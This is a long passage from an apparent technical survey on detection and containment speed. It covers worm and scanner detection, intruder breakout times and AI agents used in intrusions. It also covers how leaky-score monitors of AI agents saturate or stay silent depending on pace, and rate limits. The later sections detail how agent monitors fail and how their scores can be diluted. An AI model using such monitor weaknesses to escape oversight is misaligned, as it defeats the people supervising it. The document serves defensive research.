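**P(outcome | scanner) / P(outcome | harmless)**

In the paper's main setting, a harmless attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and a scanner's with probability 0.2. A failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Repeat attempts at the same address don't count.

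The operator sets the alarm threshold by deciding how many errors to accept. For a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. Four failures in a row raise the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which passes the upper threshold and triggers the alarm. Four successes in a row lower it to 1/256, and the detector classes the source as harmless. A success cancels a failure, so in a mixed sequence the alarm comes when failures outnumber successes by four.

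This calculation does not use elapsed time, so the four failures may take four milliseconds or four hours. In the exposure formula, a source that makes r attempts a second needs 4/r seconds to fail four times, and r × 4/r = 4 at any speed.

A scanner that sometimes succeeds will last a little longer before detection. Jung and colleagues estimate an average of 5.4 attempts, using an approximation that ignores how far the last step overshoots the threshold. Counting whole steps raises the average to about 6.6.

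The detector still has to wait for the outcome of each attempt, and if an address never answers, it must eventually stop waiting and record a failure. With a wait of one second, a source that makes ten attempts a second can make about ten more before the detector records the failure, and one that makes 4,000 a second can make about 4,000 more. Jung and colleagues assumed in their evaluation that each outcome was available to the detector immediately. They suggested that a site could approximate this with a list of its own open services, though the list might be difficult to keep up to date.

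### Results at two laboratories

They developed the test on six day-long records of connections and evaluated it on two more, one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) and one from the much smaller International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). The LBL record had 15.6 million incoming connections from 190,928 outside computers, and the ICSI record had 161,122 from 29,528. They left out every source that tried fewer than four addresses, about nine in ten at LBL, because the test cannot decide about those.

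The test caught all the scanners that Bro had flagged, after an average of 4.0 addresses at LBL and 4.3 at ICSI, and never more than six. It also caught 27 of the 32 computers at LBL that were spreading known web worms, and had not yet decided about the other five when the record ended. It wrongly flagged 33 of LBL's 2,811 harmless sources, or 1.2%, and none of ICSI's 96. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on other people's traffic. Three more were computers replying to connections that LBL had started, and the researchers left these out when they compared the three detectors on LBL's data:

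| Detector | Alarm rule | Known scanners caught (of 121) | Suspected scanners caught (of 692) | Harmless sources flagged (of 2,811) | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Random Walk | Likelihood ratio of 99 | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Bro | 20 addresses, no time limit | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 5 addresses in 60 seconds | 63 | 28 | 57 | 14.1 |

Snort's rule can raise an alarm after a source tries only five addresses, but sources had tried 14 on average by the time it did, and one had tried 369. Presumably many of them spaced their early attempts too far apart to trigger it. More than a third of its alarms were false.

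The figures for suspected scanners are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody knew for certain which unflagged sources were scanners, so the researchers called a source suspect if connections to more than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed. The test also relies on failed connections, and they admit that the argument is "nearly circular". The comparison with Bro on known scanners doesn't have this problem, because those scanners had been identified by Bro's own rule. The test needed about a fifth as many attempts as Bro to detect them.

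Better detection also produced more alarms than the laboratory could act on. The test flagged about 14,000 sources at LBL in a day, or one every six seconds, while Bro had flagged 122. LBL's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day, so somebody would have had to decide which scanners were worth blocking. That decision can take much longer than a scanner needs to make four connection attempts.

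Later work brought speed back in as extra evidence. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined a sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections, a kind of throttling that the section on rate limits covers. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, applied the sequential method to the connection rate itself. An unusually high rate is informative when the aim is to catch something that spreads fast. (CUSUM, another running total of evidence, comes up in the section on anomaly detectors.)

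### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone having to open a file. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had already patched. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cash machines to fail and airlines to cancel flights.

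The estimate of the worm's early growth rate comes mainly from a block of unused internet addresses at the University of Wisconsin, where researchers logged every packet that arrived. Nobody had reason to contact those addresses, so the packets gave a fairly clean sample of the worm's random guesses. The recording failed after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, when the fastest growth was nearly over.

The number of machines infected by an earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001. Code Red opened a connection to each address and waited for a reply, so network delays limited its speed. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and didn't wait for a reply. An infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average in the early phase, and the fastest one observed sent 26,000. An agent makes a similar jump in speed when it runs a script.

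The exposure formula assumes a steady rate, but a worm's rate grows because every infected machine starts attacking too. If the number of infected machines doubles every d seconds, one machine becomes 2^(T/d) after T seconds. With d = 8.5, that is about 130 machines after one minute and nearly 18,000 after two. Halving the delay therefore cuts the number of infected machines to its square root, whereas it would only halve the exposure to an agent acting at a steady rate. In practice, Slammer slowed down after about three minutes, when its copies were sending 55 million packets a second and competing for the same network capacity.

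Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used. The worm was unusually easy to filter because hardly any important traffic used that port. The blocks relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine well before the first block. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, because administrators cannot conceivably respond in time.

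### How fast containment has to be

Three of the Slammer investigators had also studied how quickly an automatic defence would need to act. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worms spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, roughly the number that Code Red infected. They defined reaction time as the whole delay from detecting an infection to telling every participating network and switching on the block. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95 of 100 runs.

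They compared address blacklisting with content filtering. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from a machine once it has been identified as infected. Content filtering drops any packet that contains the worm's signature, a recognisable piece of its code, wherever the packet comes from. Against a worm that made ten infection attempts a second from each infected machine, blacklisting worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering if under two hours.

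The 20 minutes follow from the model. A worm that picks addresses at random finds new victims at a rate of

**β = r × N / 2^32**

per infected machine, where r is the number of attempts per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2^32 is the number of possible addresses. With r = 10 and N = 360,000, an infected machine finds one victim about every 20 minutes. If the networks block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because one captured copy of the worm is enough to stop all the others, whereas a blacklist has to catch each infected machine separately.

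Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10% required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. For Slammer, with about 4,000 attempts a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the same formula gives one new victim every 14 seconds for each infected machine. Blacklisting would have had to start within that time, and filtering within a minute or two.

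All these figures assume that every network takes part and is notified of each infection at the same moment. When Moore and colleagues put content filters only in the 100 largest networks, a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, even with a reaction time below one second. The filters covered nearly all the paths between machines, but the worm was fast enough to spread along the few that remained. Above a certain worm speed, shortening the delay further doesn't help, and only filtering the remaining paths improves the result.

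People could not respond within the required times. Software makers usually needed days to write and test a patch, and after Code Red most of the infected machines went unpatched for sixteen days. Moore and colleagues judged that administrators could not routinely step in within 24 hours. That is twelve times the limit for filtering the slowest worm discussed here and 720 times the limit for the fastest. Their simulated worm was probably somewhat faster than the real Code Red, since the formula gives it a doubling time of about 14 minutes. But even a limit two or three times as long would have been too short for people to respond.

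### How fast intruders move in 2026

Instead of releasing a worm, most intruders get into one computer, often with a stolen password, and then look for a way to reach others. Security companies call the time between entering the first computer and reaching another "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026), a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks, put the average for financially motivated intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike bases these figures on intrusions its own analysts observed, and its announcement doesn't include the number of intrusions or the median breakout time.

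A second vendor, ReliaQuest, reports similar figures. Across thousands of incidents it investigated in 2025, the average was 34 minutes and the minimum was 4 (Feminella and Keyes, 2026, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*). Both companies sell faster detection and response, and neither sampled victims at random. Still, the two averages come from different sets of customers and differ by only five minutes, so half an hour is probably about right for the intrusions such companies see.

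*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to a second group. The median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop reflects better preparation more than faster work, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

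Mandiant also found that the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In a case like that, deciding faster about alerts would barely shorten the delay, because most of it comes before detection. At Knight Capital, most of the delay came from deciding what to do about alerts.

### AI agents inside networks

Published timings for AI agents as intruders are still scarce. (A later section covers the intrusion at Hugging Face.) In an interview reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike spoke of 26 intrusions by AI agents in 30 days, with full intrusions taking minutes. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which agents helped an attacker breach a company's network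 in just under ten hours, work that would normally take weeks. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because an intrusion can mean anything from one stolen password to control of a whole network.

*AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes CrowdStrike's detailed account of an attack on Argentine healthcare organisations. One Claude Code agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. When the organisation's defences blocked the first attempt, the agent switched to a different approach 29 seconds later, and 17 minutes after that it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. The defenders therefore had less than half a minute to act on the warning before the next attempt. CrowdStrike could reconstruct the attack because the attackers had left their agent software in publicly readable folders, so the case may not be typical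 of more careful groups.

CrowdStrike itself is now moving away from breakout time, Columbus reports, and nobody agrees on a replacement. One weakness is that an intruder may not need to move to a second computer. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), one group went from taking over an employee's account to stealing data from online services in under five minutes, without breaking out. Intruders with a valid login also make few failed attempts, so a test like Threshold Random Walk would have little evidence to count.

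The report also describes attackers who abused a company's access to a language model, sending nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, about 1,700 a second. That is the speed of a script and close to the rate at which Knight's router made trades.

### How fast defenders read their alerts

The best recent figures on alert handling come from *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which reports a survey of 250 security staff by Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for investigating alerts. Respondents estimated that analysts take an average of 55 minutes to pick up an alert and another 75 minutes to investigate it thoroughly. The medians were lower, at 23 and about 45 minutes, because a few slow teams pull up the averages. These estimates may be less reliable than times taken from a log.

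Going by the survey's averages, an investigation ends 130 minutes after the alert. That is long enough for the typical intruder in CrowdStrike's data to reach another computer four times over, and an agent acting every 1.5 seconds would complete 5,200 actions. Going by the medians, the investigation still takes more than twice the average breakout time. The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike measures breakout time from the break-in, while the survey measures from the alert, which may come later or not at all.

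The average time to pick up an alert leaves out the many alerts that nobody picks up. The average organisation in the survey left 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that at least one ignored alert had later turned out to matter. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that a survey of 1,450 security professionals by Vectra AI, another vendor, found 63% of alerts unaddressed. The gap between the two figures suggests that the surveys counted different things.

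Filtering before people get involved can greatly reduce their load. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start from 14 million automated leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. That spares the customers' analysts, but nobody sees a lead that the filter wrongly discards. AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of people, though a lead is only a signal worth checking, and companies' own agents may well trigger many of them.

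Faster investigation helps less than automatic containment, such as disabling an account or cutting a computer off from the network. Among the surveyed teams that used AI, investigation time fell by about a third on average. A cut of that size would reduce the overall average from 75 minutes to 50, not counting the wait for an analyst. ReliaQuest (2026) reports that customers who automate their response contain threats in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours by hand, although the same announcement also gives 16 hours as the maximum. The company sells the automation, and customers who adopt it may be better organised to begin with. Containment within four minutes would stop the average intruder before they reached a second computer, but the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data would already have been on one for three and a half minutes.

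## Why does an anomaly detector calibrated in seconds fail on agents, and does counting steps repair it?

Threshold Random Walk works without a clock, but many detectors keep a running score of suspicious activity that fades over minutes or hours. A common design is the leaky accumulator, in which each suspicious event raises the score, the score drains continuously, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

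Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested what happens to such scores when an agent's pace changes. The simplest monitor in the study updates its score after every action:

**new score = old score × 2^(−Δt/150) + 0.15 × e**

Here Δt is the number of seconds since the last action, and e is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise. The half-life is 150 seconds, the maximum score is 1, and the alarm sounds at 0.7.

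Suppose every action is an error. If the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, the score loses only 0.7% between actions. It passes 0.7 on the fifth error, six seconds after the first, and hits the cap on the seventh. If the agent acts once a minute, the score loses 24% between actions. It levels off at 0.15 / (1 − 2^(−60/150)), or about 0.62, where that loss equals the 0.15 that each error adds. The score never reaches 0.7, so the alarm never sounds, and the same is true at any interval longer than about 52 seconds.

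At a more ordinary error rate of three actions in ten, the score for a person who acts every 30 seconds averages about 0.35 and seldom reaches the alarm. For an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds at the same error rate, the score reaches the alarm after about 17 actions, or 25 seconds, and then stays high. Once the score is at its cap, the agent needs 52 clean actions in a row to bring it back below 0.7.

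### The same behaviour at nine speeds

Modgil used records of 20 runs in which an AI agent tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each run had 25 to 59 actions. The records had no timestamps, so Modgil could set any interval between actions and replay the same behaviour at different speeds.

The main monitor in these replays was HEART, software that models emotions. Eight rules translate the agent's actions into changes in 18 scores. One of these, "frustration", simply measures recent trouble and decays toward a resting level of 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil attached two triggers to it: a level trigger, which fires on every action while the score is at or above 0.7, and a first-crossing trigger, which fires only when the score rises through 0.7.

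| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 (of 20) | Runs in constant alarm (of 20) | Median alarms per run, level trigger | Median alarms per run, first-crossing trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150, 300 and 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A run counts as being in constant alarm if, after first reaching 0.7, the score stayed at or above that level for at least 90% of the remaining actions. Every run was in constant alarm at one second or less, and the monitor was almost silent at 60 seconds or more. In every run, the change happened between 1 and 30 seconds.

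HEART is an unusual monitor, so Modgil repeated the test with the simple accumulator above, using only the errors. The accumulator was in constant alarm in all 20 runs at zero seconds and never reached the threshold at 60 seconds or more. In four runs the tipping point fell outside the 1-to-30-second range that Modgil had predicted.

A short rule gives the approximate tipping point. The alarm stays on if

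**r ≥ (1 − 2^(−Δt/T)) × (θ − B)**

where r is the average amount an action adds to the score, T is the half-life, θ is the threshold and B is the resting level. The right-hand side is what the score loses between actions when it stands at the threshold. With r = 0.025, which is typical of these runs, HEART should tip at about 9 seconds. The rule gets the order of magnitude right, but its prediction fell within the observed range for only 8 of the 20 runs. Modgil attributes the misses to trouble arriving in bursts.

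Shortening the half-life works only if the agent's pace is known and hardly varies. The interval and the half-life enter the rule only as a ratio, so with a half-life of 7.5 seconds, the detector would score an agent acting every 1.5 seconds exactly as the original scores a person acting every 30 seconds. But one 16-second wait for a slow test would then erase 77% of the score.

### How fast the agents acted

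To see where real agents fall in the table, Modgil timed five debugging runs by gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which made one tool call per turn. The 65 intervals had a median of 1.53 seconds. Nine in ten were under 2.33 seconds, only two were above 5, and the longest, a full run of a slow test suite, was 15.87. At that pace, the level trigger is in alarm all or nearly all the time.

The detector still failed when the timing was uneven. When Modgil replayed the 20 runs with the measured sequences of intervals, the score in 19 of them crossed the threshold once and stayed above it. HEART's score takes about 88 seconds of quiet to fall from the cap to 0.7, which is over five times the longest measured pause.

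These timings are only weak support for general claims, because they come from one small model working on small code repositories, and larger models with long reasoning can be much slower. Modgil first claimed that real coding agents work firmly within the constant-alarm range, but limited this claim in the paper's second version to the agents measured. The second version also corrects the source of the timings, which was the test loop itself rather than a logging tool for Claude Code. Modgil also withdrew a correlation between the two monitors' tipping points, which arose only because both depend on the error rate.

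The narrower claim draws on a companion paper that Modgil lists as forthcoming, *SoK: Clocks, Counts, and Evidence Floors in Stateful Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents*. According to the correction, it finds that a production system running frontier models acted more slowly than the test loop, though the tasks and the model's maker also differed. The monitor had too little evidence in the production system's shorter sessions, and no session reached the cap. The simple accumulator would have the same problem, because it needs at least five errors at any speed and a ten-action session with a 30% error rate has about three.

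An error in Modgil's *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) led to this study. That paper reported that agents build up frustration faster than it fades, but the software had passed HEART an interval of zero seconds every time, so nothing ever faded. HEART's rules also had no way to lower frustration when an agent recovered, so the absence of recovery was not evidence about the agents.

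A single author did all this work, and the evidence that the predictions came before the results is weak. For one set of tests, the file of predictions was last saved four minutes before the report of results. Readers don't have to take much of the main result on trust, though, because they can check it from the formula. It is less certain how many real deployments fall on each side. Even deployments within one company may fall on different sides, if one team uses a quick model and another uses one that reasons for several minutes before each step.

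### Counting actions with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It subtracts a fixed allowance per observation, however much time has passed. In Modgil's version, the sum changes after each action as follows:

**new sum = max(0, old sum + e − 0.10)**

CUSUM triggers an alarm when its sum reaches 1. Each error adds 0.9 and each clean action subtracts 0.1, so starting from zero, two errors within ten actions trigger an alarm. The alarms were identical at all nine intervals in all 20 runs because the formula doesn't include Δt.

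A detector can raise the same alarms at every speed and still be a poor one. Modgil plots CUSUM at 26 alarms, apparently the median per run, though the runs had only 25 to 59 actions. The count is this high because error rates ranged from 9% to 64%. In nearly every run, errors exceeded the 10% that the allowance covers, so the sum kept growing. With these settings, CUSUM seems to have raised alarms almost constantly too, at every speed.

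A detector that counts actions instead of seconds still depends on the agent's normal error rate, but that is easier to fix than a dependence on the clock. Suppose agents normally make errors on 30% of actions and a struggling agent on 60%. If the detector adds 1 to a running sum for each error and subtracts an allowance of 0.45 for each action, the sum tends to fall by 0.15 per action in normal work and rise by 0.15 when the agent is struggling. A struggling agent therefore takes about seven actions to raise the sum from 0 to an alarm threshold of 1. The engineer must know the normal error rate, but doesn't have to guess how fast next year's model will be.

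Counting actions also has drawbacks. CUSUM then doesn't measure speed, so an agent that goes from one action a second to a thousand looks unchanged if its error rate per action stays the same. An agent can also offset its errors with clean actions. It takes nine to cancel one error, which a person would need four and a half minutes to perform and a fast agent less than 14 seconds. An agent could do this unintentionally, just by reading a few harmless files.

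Each agent needs its own score, because pooling agents causes trouble for both methods. Forty agents that each act once a minute produce an action every 1.5 seconds, so a shared leaky score behaves as it would for one fast agent. A shared CUSUM with the 10% allowance can instead miss a failing agent. If one of the forty fails at everything and the rest make no errors, the overall error rate is 2.5%, which is below the allowance, so the alarm never sounds.

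Some safety conditions also depend on real time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes monitors for agent workflows in which every observation of a tool advances a "logical clock". A rule on such a clock might require that an agent checked an account balance within its last five steps. If one of those steps was an overnight wait for approval, the balance could be badly out of date and still pass. As the paper points out, a limit on age in physical time needs timestamps. (What should count as one step is a separate difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

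Tests of other step-based monitors have had mixed results. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that learns which states agents pass through and flags runs that keep looping. For SWE-agent, a programming agent, 86% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 96% of failures, for an F1 score of 0.904 out of 1. But the paper also gives a "lift" of only 1.02. If this has its usual meaning, the flags were correct 1.02 times as often as random ones would have been. In that case, about 84% of the runs failed, and a monitor that flagged every run would score about 0.91. On airline customer-service tasks, the F1 score was only 0.776, but the flags improved more on chance, with a lift of 1.27. On two other datasets, the monitor raised too many alarms.

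Even checking after a fixed number of steps can mean checking at the wrong times. *Cadence* (2026), which presents a monitor of the same name for coding agents, found that guidance given this way swung between too much and too little. Its monitor adjusts how often it checks based on how well the run seems to be going, and raised the share of problems solved by up to 25% over agents without a monitor.

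### Alarming only at the first crossing

Modgil's other repair keeps the clock-based score and changes the trigger. The new trigger fires when the score rises past 0.7 and cannot fire again until the score falls below 0.5. In a live run of 32 actions, it fired once, while the level trigger was on for 25 actions. Across all the replays, it fired zero to three times per run.

Detecting crossings stops the constant alarm, but a score that levels off at 0.62 never crosses 0.7, so both triggers miss it. The table shows this at 30 seconds and above, where the first-crossing trigger's median is zero. A team with agents that slow would still have a monitor that never fires. Modgil says that detecting crossings avoids the problem at every cadence, but that is true only of the constant alarm.

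A single alarm is also easier to miss, and it may mask later problems. Suppose harmless test failures by a fast agent have pushed the simple accumulator to its cap. The score needs 150 seconds without errors to fall to 0.5, and the agent can take 100 actions in that time. If any of those actions are dangerous, the monitor raises no new alarm.

The two repairs could be combined. CUSUM would make the score independent of speed, and a first-crossing trigger would prevent repeated alarms. CUSUM would still need a sensible allowance, or its sum would never fall far enough for a second alarm.

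### When should anyone step in?

A detector can raise the same alarms at every speed and still raise them at the wrong moments. To test for this, Modgil asked three trained annotators to mark the actions in one 56-action coding run where the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or say what it was unsure about.

The three annotators hardly agreed. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.047, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The most similar pair reached 0.349 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa. Modgil also had to discard one annotator's first attempt, which had marked 53 of the 56 actions.

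Language models did no better as judges. The smallest one tested never recommended stepping in, whether it was given the last three thoughts or the whole run so far. When Claude was given the same material twice, it recommended a rethink at 6 actions the first time and 13 the second.

The exact figures could easily change, since they come from only one run and three annotators. The agent in this run also eventually solved its problem, which may have made the right moment to interrupt unusually hard to identify. Agreement seems to be better when reviewers are judging danger. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers judge which of 125 agent actions were risky, and they reached a kappa of 0.52, or moderate agreement. The measures and tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is plausibly easier to judge whether a deletion is risky than whether an agent has been stuck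 long enough to interrupt.

Badly timed alarms do harm if someone acts on them. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) found that stepping in during a run changed success rates by anything from nothing to a loss of 26 percentage points on tasks that agents mostly completed. On ALFWorld, a test where they mostly failed, it helped by 2.8 points. The paper gives a simple condition for when intervention pays. Let p be the chance that a run will fail, r the chance that intervening rescues a failing run, and d the chance that it spoils a good one. Intervening gains p × r and costs (1 − p) × d, so it is worthwhile only if

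**p > d / (r + d)**

If intervention rescues one failing run in five and spoils one good run in ten, it reduces failures only when p, the probability that a run will fail, exceeds one third. An operator can't use an alarm that is always on to identify the runs above this threshold. The threshold assumes that all failures are equally bad, but a security team would accept many spoiled runs to prevent one stolen database.

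### Baselines learned from people

Many companies run user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to watch for intruders and dishonest staff. Microsoft describes UEBA as collecting data on users and on non-human entities such as servers, defining a baseline of typical behaviour, and flagging departures from it. A common measure of departure is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between an account's activity and the average.

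Suppose a company's staff average 120 actions an hour, with a standard deviation of 40, and the monitor flags any rate above 240, which is three standard deviations above the average. An agent acting every 1.5 seconds performs 2,400 actions an hour, which is 57 standard deviations above the average, so the monitor flags every such agent all day.

The company may then retrain the monitor on current activity. If half the accounts now belong to agents, the average becomes 1,260 actions an hour and the standard deviation about 1,140, so the new limit is nearly 4,700. The monitor no longer flags any of the agents. It also misses a thief who takes over an employee's account and works at ten times that person's normal speed. Separate baselines for people and agents would avoid this, as long as the company knows which accounts belong to agents.

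Baselines were hard to maintain even before agents arrived. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that people's behaviour changes over time, that a model trained at one company rarely works at another, and that both rules and learned models produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

The best recent evidence from real computers concerns hand-written rules. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of June 2026 data from the company's security monitoring of Windows machines. Programming agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered rules that had previously fired almost only on malicious activity. Measured by number of machines, 56% of the blocked activity involved access to stored passwords and other credentials. One agent skill decrypted browser data, almost certainly to automate a browser for its user. Sophos says the shift "is not large yet", and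 The Hacker News (2026) cautions that the data gives only a narrow view of one company's customers.

These alarms came from rules about what a program does, not how fast it acts. But one of Sophos's examples shows how uneven an agent's pace can be. Codex tried to download a Python installer with a Windows tool that attackers often abuse. Sophos's software blocked it, and Codex tried again one second later. The next listed attempts came ten minutes after that, and three seconds later Codex switched to another tool. Over the ten-minute gap, a score with a 150-second half-life would lose 94% of its value unless other errors added to it, while a count of blocked attempts would stay the same.

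Sophos has adjusted one old rule to reduce false alarms from agents, and expects to tune others. This carries the same danger as retraining, because a rule that exempts everything a known agent does also exempts an attacker who has hijacked that agent. The Hacker News suggests limiting exceptions to routine matters such as repeated downloads, and continuing to block access to credentials no matter who attempts it.

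### Separate baselines for agents

A company has to find its agents before it can give them their own baselines. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that behaviour alone can't identify them, because an ordinary program can start the same processes and open the same kinds of connections as an agent. They tested this with 12 synthetic agents and what they call behavioural twins, the same programs connected to a service that wasn't AI. Two rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. The test used a single workstation, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector would work across a company.

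Their detector also has a timing problem. It runs once an hour, and for some AI services it relies on a record of recent connections that Windows keeps for only one to five minutes. Scans caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time.

Baselines may work better for agents than for people once a company knows which accounts are agents. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce described a system that uses baselines for agents in a March 2026 talk. According to a summary, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the system monitors more than 12,000 active agents a day and compares each session with the history of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It produces fewer than 30 alerts from about 1.8 million prompts a day. Comparing agents with their own past gave far fewer false alarms than using user baselines alone, because an agent's work is more constrained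 and predictable than a person's.

Several of the system's measures also don't depend on speed. It counts database calls per session and calculates the share of available data an agent has read, and neither figure changes if the agent works faster. But the summary doesn't give the number of attacks missed, so the short list of alerts isn't evidence that the system catches most abuse.

An anomaly detector gives noisy results for a new agent for about 14 days, while it builds a baseline of the agent's normal behavior. That works for a customer-service agent that runs for years, but OpenAI's fleet for the Navier–Stokes problem finished in under four days. Short-lived agents would need a baseline taken from similar agents.

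Splunk, which sells behavioural analytics, argues in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* that agents are "a new entity type, not a new paradigm" and that the main difficulty is collecting data on what they do. Salesforce's experience partly supports this, since its system uses ordinary deviations from a baseline, and its engineers had to fix logs that didn't record which agent had acted. But better data won't fix a score whose half-life is set for the wrong speed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested several kinds of baseline, including one that learns the usual order of events and ignores their timing. An agent could speed up twentyfold without affecting that baseline, but one built on hourly counts, also tested in the study, would register a large change.

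Current products for agents also tend to detect anomalies after they happen. Microsoft sets a baseline for each agent registered with its Entra identity service and flags events such as a spike in the agent's sign-ins. All of these detections run offline, so they don't stop a suspicious sign-in as it happens. Salesforce's system worked in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours. An agent acting every 1.5 seconds could complete 28,800 to 57,600 actions in that time. The team planned to score sessions while they were still running and to shut down the most extreme ones automatically, but only after testing the system against staged attacks.

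## Do rate limits and action budgets bound the harm?

Rate limits and action budgets restrict how much an agent can do whether it behaves well or badly, so unlike an anomaly detector, they don't have to detect a problem first. They can therefore limit the potential harm while a slow detector or a busy analyst catches up. A rate limit caps how much the agent can do in a given period, while an action budget caps the total, however long the agent takes.

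### A hundred actions a minute

The simplest rate limiter is a fixed-window counter. With a limit of 100 actions a minute, it counts actions from the start of each clock minute, blocks any after the hundredth, and resets to zero when the next minute begins. It doesn't require the actions to be spaced evenly, one every 0.6 seconds, so a script that performs 1,000 operations a second can use the whole allowance in a tenth of a second.

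The script can also use two allowances back to back. If it sends 100 requests in the last tenth of a second of one minute and 100 more in the first tenth of a second of the next, the counter admits all 200 in a fifth of a second. Appwrite, which makes software for running apps, describes this flaw and notes that all blocked programs regain their allowance at once, so those that retry on a timer tend to send requests together just after the reset. Appwrite still recommends fixed windows as a coarse safeguard against runaway scripts, where a double burst does little harm. A sliding window, which always counts the last 60 seconds, prevents the double burst but still lets all 100 actions through in a tenth of a second.

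A token bucket controls bursts separately from the long-run rate. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second, and any overflow is lost. Each action takes one token. If the bucket is empty, the limiter can refuse the action, delay it until a token arrives, or let it through with a mark. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves that however the agent times its actions,

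**actions in time t ≤ b + r × t**

This is because the agent starts with at most b tokens, receives at most r × t more, and can't act without one.

With a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 100 a minute, the agent can still take 200 actions in the first minute, no fewer than the fixed window allows around its boundary. Shrinking the bucket to ten tokens limits a script to ten quick actions and then one every 0.6 seconds, for at most 110 in the first minute. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), adds a peak rate to the same bound. With a peak of two actions a second, the small bucket would allow three actions in the first second instead of eleven.

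Bucket size hardly matters over longer periods, because r × t keeps growing. The small bucket allows 144,010 actions in a day. To limit exposure to ten actions during a thirty-minute delay, an operator would need a one-token bucket that refills every 200 seconds, and hardly any agent could do useful work at that pace.

A limit of 100 actions a minute also doesn't slow an ordinary agent's own decisions, because an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds takes only 40 actions a minute. The limit does restrain scripts and fleets of agents.

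### Fifty agents, fifty allowances

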